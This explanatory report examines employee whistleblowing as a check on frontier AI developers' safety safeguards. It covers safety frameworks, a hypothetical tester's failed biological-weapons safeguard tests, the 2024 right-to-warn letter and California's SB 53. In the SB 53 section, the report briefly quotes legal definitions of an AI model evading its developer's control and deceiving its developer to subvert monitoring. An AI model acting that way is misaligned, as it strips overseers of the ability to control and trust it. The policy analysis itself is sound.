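# Employee whistleblowing as a check on inadequate AI safeguards

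## Why the adequacy of AI safeguards may depend on employees

Whistleblowing is when an employee, or someone else with inside access, reports danger or wrongdoing to a superior, an authority or the public. In the United States, federal laws protect whistleblowers in aviation, mining, nuclear power and several other industries. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, largely decide for themselves which of a model's abilities are dangerous and whether their protections are good enough. Where no outside body must check those decisions, the employees who saw the test results may be the only people able to contest them.

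### Who sets the standard

A developer sets out its approach to severe risks in a safety framework, a public document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for newer laws in California, New York and the European Union.

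The core rule of a framework is that if a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous capability, called the capability threshold, the developer must have safeguards of a certain strength in place. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, limiting who gets access, monitoring accounts and protecting the model's files from theft. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

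Much therefore depends on the word "sufficiently", and the company decides what it means. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an internal "governance function" must find the remaining risk "acceptable" before release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment.

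The companies that set the thresholds can also change them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a forthcoming model, Astra, had come near the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model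 had reached the threshold and described the safeguards this required.

That conclusion counts somewhat in favour of self-assessment, since a company that wanted to avoid extra work had good reason to find its model just below the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also describes treating models as past a threshold when tests could not rule it out. Self-assessment is weaker at the next step, when the company decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Tests can at least partly show whether a model has a capability, but judging the safeguards also requires someone to decide how much remaining risk is too much.

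Few companies have said how much risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a terse document does badly. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since, but the revisions have not changed much on risk tolerance. Google still refers to "acceptable" risk and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

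### A tester's result

In a hypothetical case, a safety tester at a frontier developer examines a model that is past the company's threshold for biological weapons. With the safeguards on, the tester tries 100 times to get serious help towards such a weapon, and the model gives it 12 times. The tester thinks the safeguards are inadequate, but managers call the result acceptable. The company's framework states no pass mark that would settle the disagreement.

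The tester and the managers both have a case. Twelve in 100 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. At 12%, if attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 72% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.88¹⁰), which is the tester's main worry. The managers can reply that most attackers lack a professional tester's skill, that account monitoring would probably catch a person who kept trying, and that one serious answer is far from enough to produce a weapon. They might add that a rival's model is no safer. Google expressly allows this consideration when it judges remaining risk, reasoning that a release adds little danger if an equally capable and less protected model is already public.

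Real frameworks would not settle the dispute either. OpenAI commits to setting an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it chooses the threshold itself for each deployment. An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic comes closer to a measurable standard, because it commits to filters at least as robust as its own earlier system, the first "Constitutional Classifiers". A tester at Anthropic could compare the 12 successes with that system's record but still would not know whether either system was safe enough.

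### What an adequacy review consists of

In an adequacy review, someone outside the developer judges whether its safeguards are sufficient for the capability in question. The reviewer needs access to the evidence, which in the tester's case means the record of all 100 attempts and whatever the company knows about how well its monitoring works. The reviewer also needs the technical judgement to tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds dangerous. The review needs a stated standard, preferably set before the results came in. A negative finding must also have a consequence, such as a delay or tighter limits on access, or the developer can treat the review as advice.

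Much existing oversight lacks at least one of these. Stelling and colleagues had expertise and explicit criteria, but they worked from public documents and had no power to impose changes. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the evidence but is part of the company. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts whether its safeguards are sufficient, but is not required to. Anthropic itself believes third parties should ultimately determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

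Until such bodies exist, employees fill part of the gap, and at least one developer relies on them to do so. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its policy notes that they "will be in a position to raise concerns" if the public version leaves out too much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation together and did not offer either as a substitute for the other.

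### When the law protects a report

The tester needs no statute to tell a manager that 12 in 100 is too many, but the law matters because the employer may punish the tester for saying so. Any punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion, or loss of pay or equity, is retaliation. A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids retaliation for it. The tester's protection depends on who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what remedy follows if the employer retaliates.

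A law that covers only employees may leave out a tester who works for a contractor. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from four groups that favour new legislation, recommends protecting contractors, unpaid advisers and interns too. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, covers a narrower group, and its main protection applies only to employees with safety duties.

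The tester's position is weakest on whether the law covers what they want to report. Some laws protect reports of illegal acts, and Wilson and colleagues cite California's general whistleblower statute as an example. Others, such as New York's, protect reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. Both kinds typically require reasonable cause to believe the allegation rather than proof. But the managers in the example have broken no obvious rule. Even a law that required developers to follow their own frameworks would help the tester little, because a company can hardly violate a standard it never stated. The tester would do better under a law that protects reports of danger, though a court might still ask whether a 12% failure rate in a test is a specific risk.

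Protection also depends on whether the employee reports to the employer, a government body or the public, including the press. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not one who tells a newspaper. Wilson and colleagues argue that the conflict with trade secrets is smaller than companies fear, because a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even if the method used to reach it is. The tester has another reason to avoid the press, which is that an account detailed enough to convince experts could also show attackers which requests get past the safeguards.

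Reinstatement and back pay are remedies for losing a job, and they help less against subtler retaliation. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee predicted "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". One quotation cannot show how common that expectation is, but a tester quietly left off the next important project would have a harder time proving retaliation than one fired the day after making a report.

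A tester's whistleblower protections depend on where the tester works. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for laboratory staff, explains that California and the European Union both have whistleblower rules that apply to frontier developers. The two sets of rules differ in whom and what they protect.

### From a report to a check

Legal protection can make it safer for employees to speak, but protection alone doesn't make a disclosure effective. Someone inside the developer must know of the problem and report it, and the recipient must understand the report and be able to compel a change. These four steps are the test for every law and case in the sections below. If any step fails, the safeguards still depend on the developer's goodwill.

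Knowledge inside a large company is patchy. A tester who knows about 12 bad answers may not know how quickly another team closes suspicious accounts, although the adequacy of the safeguards depends on both. The company also controls how far this knowledge spreads. OpenAI employees can request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but there are limits for highly sensitive information, which could easily include tests on biological weapons.

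The tester needs a reporting channel that fits the complaint. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how it is implemented, and a dispute over 12 in 100 seems to fall under implementation. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, gives staff a choice of recipients and updates its board every quarter. However, its channel is for potential noncompliance with the policy, and a manager who uses discretion the policy allows has arguably complied. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations, which might suit a tester who is unsure (Anthropic, 2026). The governance section of Google's framework mentions escalation procedures but no channel for employees. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, called that section "thin". Employees may be even less familiar with outside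 channels. Another employee in the survey knew of no way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

The tester's coworkers can interpret the data without help, but officials often can't. Wilson and colleagues list the shortage of qualified technical staff in government among the reasons the state knows much less about AI risks than the companies do. A reader without training might see the result as a scandal or as an 88% success rate, and the managers will have a plausible explanation ready.

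The people who understand a test result best usually lack the power to compel a change. The tester's team cannot hold back a model, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend that management do so. A chief executive can stop a release but may be the person whose judgement the tester disputes. A regulator can order only what the law allows. A newspaper cannot order anything, though bad publicity sometimes has the same effect as an order. Managers who expect their staff to speak up may also be more careful in the first place, an effect that a count of actual disclosures would not capture.

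## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and what companies changed afterwards

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, in which departing employees promised not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox who saw the document, reported on 17 May that it applied for the rest of the signer's life. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, according to the passage of Piper's report that Willison (2024) reproduced. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

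The terms appear to go back to 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether those people were content or had signed one.

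Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI governance researcher who forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. In a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he valued the equity at stake at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. AIWI puts it at nearly $2 million. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still barred him from disclosing inside information, such as the results of safety tests.

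OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the clause and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then obtained company documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other senior executives, Gizmodo reported. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo therefore lost nothing, though he could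 not have known that when he refused to sign.

OpenAI's retreat was voluntary, and the law that had let the company propose such agreements did not change. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, pointed out that the company had not said whether it might bar critics from ever selling their equity. Under such a bar, employees would gain little from keeping their shares.

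### What the signatories asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Kokotajlo, who helped organise the letter, said they feared retaliation. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, less than two weeks after the company had promised to release most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there, according to AIWI.

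The signatories wrote that AI companies hold much non-public information, including about "the adequacy of their protective measures", and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Employees have some of this information, but confidentiality agreements stop them from taking it to anyone except the company that may be ignoring the problem. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law offers little help because it focuses on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet ...".

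The hypothetical tester is in that position, because 12 successes in 100 attempts point to no obvious breach of law. The signatories somewhat overstated the gap, because some laws, such as New York's, also cover reports of danger. Their case for disclosure applied only "so long as there is no effective government oversight", and Kokotajlo told the New York Times that a democratically accountable body should be in charge.

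The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that bar risk-related criticism, or punish critics by withholding financial benefits they had earned. Saunders explained that this principle covers opinions and public information, not company secrets. OpenAI had conceded most of this principle twelve days before the letter.

The second principle called for an anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees had to be able to verify the anonymity rather than take the company's word for it. Saunders wanted each report to reach all the recipients at once. His example of a bad system was a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may want to keep the matter quiet. The independent organisation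 would have to protect confidential information, but it could say publicly that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a certain issue.

An organisation like that would provide something close to an adequacy review, since it would have expertise, some inside evidence and no stake in the result. But it would see only what employees chose to send, and the letter did not propose giving it the power to delay a release.

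Under the third principle, companies would support "a culture of open criticism" and also let employees take concerns to the public, provided they protected trade secrets. Saunders supported this because companies can define confidential information as everything not already public. Under such a definition, an employee who heard colleagues openly say they did not care whether a system made fair decisions could not repeat it outside the company, even though it would reveal nothing about how the technology works.

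Under the fourth principle, companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that such people should not release more than necessary, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public. Saunders gave the example of a company that promises to respond to concerns within 30 days and fails to, after which the employee talks to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum.

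That example is easy because the company never answers, whereas the tester's managers would promptly answer that 12 in 100 is acceptable. The tester might then conclude that the process had failed, while the company could reply that it had worked and the tester had lost the argument. The letter does not define failure in a way that would settle this. An opinion from the independent organisation would help most in such a case, because neither side could easily dismiss it as self-interested.

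### Objections and answers

The day the letter came out, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized it for giving few details. The one specific complaint the newsletter found in the New York Times story concerned OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Some OpenAI employees believed that version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

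Platformer also suggested that the letter lacked detail because the signatories' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. This is plausible, but readers still could not judge how serious the hidden problems were. The letter argued for a right to disclose but gave almost no evidence about whether any particular safeguard was inadequate.

Companies' most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. On the page that introduces its reporting policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still prohibits except where the law protects the disclosure. It also says its technology has implications for US national security (OpenAI, 2026). Saunders answered by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. He defined a trade secret as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. By that definition,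 the tester could report the rate of 12 in 100 because it would not help a rival build the model.

The fallback is harder to defend on this point because Saunders described it as covering all confidential information related to a concern, which includes trade secrets. He answered that employees would never need the fallback if the other processes were fair and responsive. As an example of abuse, he described an employee who ignores a working anonymous process and posts a rant online that includes intellectual property.

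The independent organisation would largely solve the security problem, because experts could examine the tester's method without publishing it for attackers to copy. An employee who went to the press would have to decide alone which details were safe to reveal, and specialists in biological weapons would probably disagree about some of those decisions.

Openness may also damage trust within teams. People may speak less frankly in meetings, or write less down, if they think a colleague could later repeat it to a reporter. Saunders argued instead that companies are healthier when people can discuss small concerns openly, because a cover-up tends to become the bigger story. Both effects could be real. The letter's requirement to try internal and confidential routes first reduces the damage to trust but does not remove it, because colleagues would still know that public disclosure was possible.

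OpenAI did not publicly address these arguments. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous employee hotline the company had opened in April. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Some OpenAI insiders also took the exit agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. An SEC rule prohibits impeding anyone from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law. Whistleblowers submitted a formal complaint in June 2024, and a letter of 1 July urged the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to act on it. The letter was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

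The letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that OpenAI made staff keep the agreements secret and give up the financial rewards US law offers whistleblowers. By then OpenAI had promised to change its exit paperwork. The whistleblowers' lawyers argued that the promise should not end the matter, because the SEC had once penalised the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality agreement that KBR had agreed to correct.

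Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of times employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). That number would have shown whether the consent requirement had affected actual reports.

The public record does not show that the SEC acted. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the agency had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). AIWI's later case study found no public disclosure of any direct action. The SEC still enforces the rule, though. In May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements in which former staff gave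 up whistleblower rewards, a practice very similar to one alleged against OpenAI (Morrison Foerster, *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026*, 2026).

Even a successful complaint would have done little for the tester. The SEC can punish a company for silencing people who want to report securities violations, but it has no general authority to decide whether a filter against biological weapons works well enough. It might investigate if a company had misled investors about the filter.

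### What the companies now allow

The clearest change since 2024 is to non-disparagement clauses, which bar former employees from criticizing the company. OpenAI dropped them from its standard exit paperwork. Anthropic, whose standard severance agreements had contained similar terms, began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checks whether each company has made clear that such agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In the results AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0.

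A zero means the company has published no such assurance, but it doesn't necessarily silence its staff. Still, these contracts can also hurt people outside OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) lists press coverage of Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote an exposé of Meta and faced bankruptcy after a ban on criticising the company.

Companies have moved less far towards the anonymous process that the signatories wanted. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal reporting policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined a report about AI safety as a report that someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. The signatories had criticised whistleblower law for the same limitation.

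The January 2026 version is much broader. OpenAI (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. One of its examples is "insufficient mitigations for known misuse or safety risks", which fits the tester's complaint almost exactly. Employees and contractors can report through an anonymous line, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them. It also tells them they may go to an outside authority at any time without informing the company.

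OpenAI, however, handles safety concerns differently from alleged misconduct. A misconduct report can lead to a formal investigation, and the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to determine whether the right decision-makers have acted on sufficient information. The team may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or it may conclude that the appropriate people have already considered the question. Because this process checks how the company reached its decision and not whether the safeguards are adequate, the tester's managers could pass the review by showing that they knew about the 12 successes when they approved the model.

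AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it began the revision before receiving them. In AIWI's view, the main remaining gaps were that employees could not appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee, and that the promise not to retaliate might not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires. OpenAI also offers no route to an independent expert organisation.

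Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while separate, unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. Staff can now choose who receives their reports, which is a real improvement because the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

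The tester would still face an awkward choice at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an alert system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of the company's safety commitments. A complaint that the safeguards are too weak fits the forum, but Anthropic promises anonymity only for the violations channel.

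Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in late 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though Google's general code of conduct gives employees and contractors ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. According to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also covers only its own workforce, and publishing it let outsiders find the gaps. In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that still had not published their policies.

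Companies have conceded least on public disclosure. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and in October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers over what it described as their handling of sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Only the European appendix to its policy comes near the letter's fallback. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect a public disclosure if earlier reports brought no appropriate action in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if an authority might expose the employee to retaliation. That exception comes from European law, and OpenAI has not extended it to staff in California.

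The letter was only partly responsible for these changes. OpenAI opened its hotline and withdrew its exit agreements before the letter appeared. Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest policies followed California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The letter may have influenced that law more than it influenced the companies directly. AIWI lists it among the influences on SB 53, and the expert report that California's governor commissioned before the law mentions the letter's demands.

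### Whether employees trust the channels

A reporting channel is of little use if employees do not know about it or are afraid to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and ran an anonymous survey. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of those interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. One respondent wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

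These findings show that distrust exists but not how common it is. AIWI gives no sample size, response rate or breakdown by company with them. It also campaigns for better whistleblowing systems and helps people with concerns, so the insiders who talk to it may be unusually worried. Much of the evidence predates the policies of December 2025 and January 2026.

Without data from the companies, outsiders cannot tell whether an internal report has ever led one of them to strengthen a safeguard. AIWI has asked them to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what happened as a result and how many people later complained of retaliation. None was publishing this information when AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025. Anthropic has since promised to monitor its reporting system and review it internally and externally, which could produce such data.

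AIWI also warns that internal reporting can be dangerous for employees. It cites SEC figures that 75% of whistleblower award recipients had first reported internally, and that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. Because most people report internally first, most retaliation would involve internal reporters even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The gap between 75% and 95% might point to some extra danger, but award recipients and victims of retaliation are different groups. The legal risk is clearer, because the US Supreme Court has held that people who report only within their company do not qualify for the anti-retaliation protection of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law on reports to the SEC.

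As of March 2026, AIWI's *Case Studies* collects 22 published whistleblowing cases, chosen from more than 70 that the group had identified. Six involve named people and 16 involve anonymous sources. Most of the named whistleblowers first reported internally and went outside the company when that failed. This cannot show that internal channels usually fail, because concerns that companies fixed quietly would rarely become public.

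AIWI found that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect. The case most like the tester's is that of Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee who warned in 2024 that the company's image generator could produce violent and harmful pictures. Jones first raised the problem inside the company, then went to regulators and the public. Microsoft changed the product, and Jones still works there. Anyone with access to an image generator can check whether it produces violent pictures, so his warning must have been easier to confirm than one based on a secret biological weapons test would be.

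The anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, include more detail about conditions inside frontier developers. According to AIWI's summaries, OpenAI cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and xAI had only two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025. Such information would help an outside reviewer decide where to look, but it describes the effort behind the safeguards, not how often they fail. AIWI drew it from public reports and did not ask the companies to confirm it.

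### Later public warnings

Many more employees have signed public statements since 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter concerned the speed of the whole industry and did not report on any company's safeguards.

The signatories also had less reason to fear their employers than the 2024 signatories, who had accused companies of silencing staff. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September the developers themselves were asking for outside limits. A New York legislator told Axios that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If AI developers are doing the same, employees' evidence about what their companies do in private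 would be more valuable than another joint statement.

Some employees have warned the public by resigning, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. People who resign can speak more freely about their reasons, but many still hold back what they know. *Why I left Google DeepMind* criticizes what its writer, a former employee, saw as weak restrictions in a Google contract and broken promises on AI ethics. The essay relies on the writer's own actions, public information and official communications, and says little about private conversations. The writer acknowledges that readers cannot verify the descriptions of those conversations and that the omitted material would have supported the argument.

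Employees who sign their names have thus mostly offered opinions, while many of the specific facts about safety work have come from people who stayed anonymous. Anonymity makes sense when a disclosure can get someone fired, but it makes the facts hard for the public to check. In July 2024, for example, unnamed OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had "squeezed" safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. Grassley quoted their account in his letter to Altman, but by then the model had been on the market for more than two months.

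## California's SB 53 and the employees it protects

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

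The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code, which protect employees who report danger or violations. The final law gives this new protection only to a group it calls covered employees, and it sets an exact standard for the danger they may report. The opening summary of the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, is less precise on both points, referring to "an employee" who reports a "critical risk".

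### Who may report, and what

SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report the developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53's rules for companies.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), will materially contribute to mass harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, and it must all come from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

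- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretences) if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

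Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of a critical safety incident that determines who is a covered employee. Any of four events qualifies:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results;
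- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 uses a second, narrower definition for the incidents that companies must report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which counts tampering with or stealing the weights only if someone dies or is hurt. The Labor Code definition also counts loss of property, and this difference could matter a great deal. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such a loss, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a developer's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only its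 members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. The hypothetical tester should qualify on either reading, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons means assessing one of the listed risks.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger that has not yet caused any harm. The list of four incidents only determines whose jobs make them covered employees. Some critics have misread it as a list of what an employee may report. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press, for example, concluded that employees mostly have no protection until injury or death has occurred. When the newspaper put the question to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, he replied, "I think it would be before or after", which is less firm than an employee about to risk a career would want.

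### Where a report may go

Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in the version in force since January 2026, protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It also protects those who report internally to a superior, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Employees can reach the Attorney General through the existing whistleblower hotline.

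Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, observed that SB 53 does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must mean California's, since another part of the law requires the same official to report to the state legislature. The meaning of "federal authority" is less clear, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI think it may not cover a member of Congress.

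The list does not include journalists or external evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models. A tester who gave the 12 bad answers to a reporter would have no protection under section 1107.1, even if an attack seemed imminent.

A developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Such a requirement would now be illegal if it blocked a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. However, the section does not forbid a promise not to criticise the company in public, as long as the employee can still make protected reports. It also does not mention former employees or the cancellation of vested equity, which were central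 to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Cancelling a current employee's equity because of a protected report would presumably be retaliation, but a former employee would have a weaker case.

### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

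The quarterly briefing would help the tester because managers could no longer keep the disagreement over the 12 in 100 figure from the directors. But the directors might learn of it only after the model was on the market, and the section doesn't require them to overrule management.

The law does not define a reasonable process. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could let the channel be run by its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. That is a serious weakness for the tester, because a report that mentioned the result of a particular biological weapons test would point to the small team that knew it.

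An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them, even though they used the channel properly.

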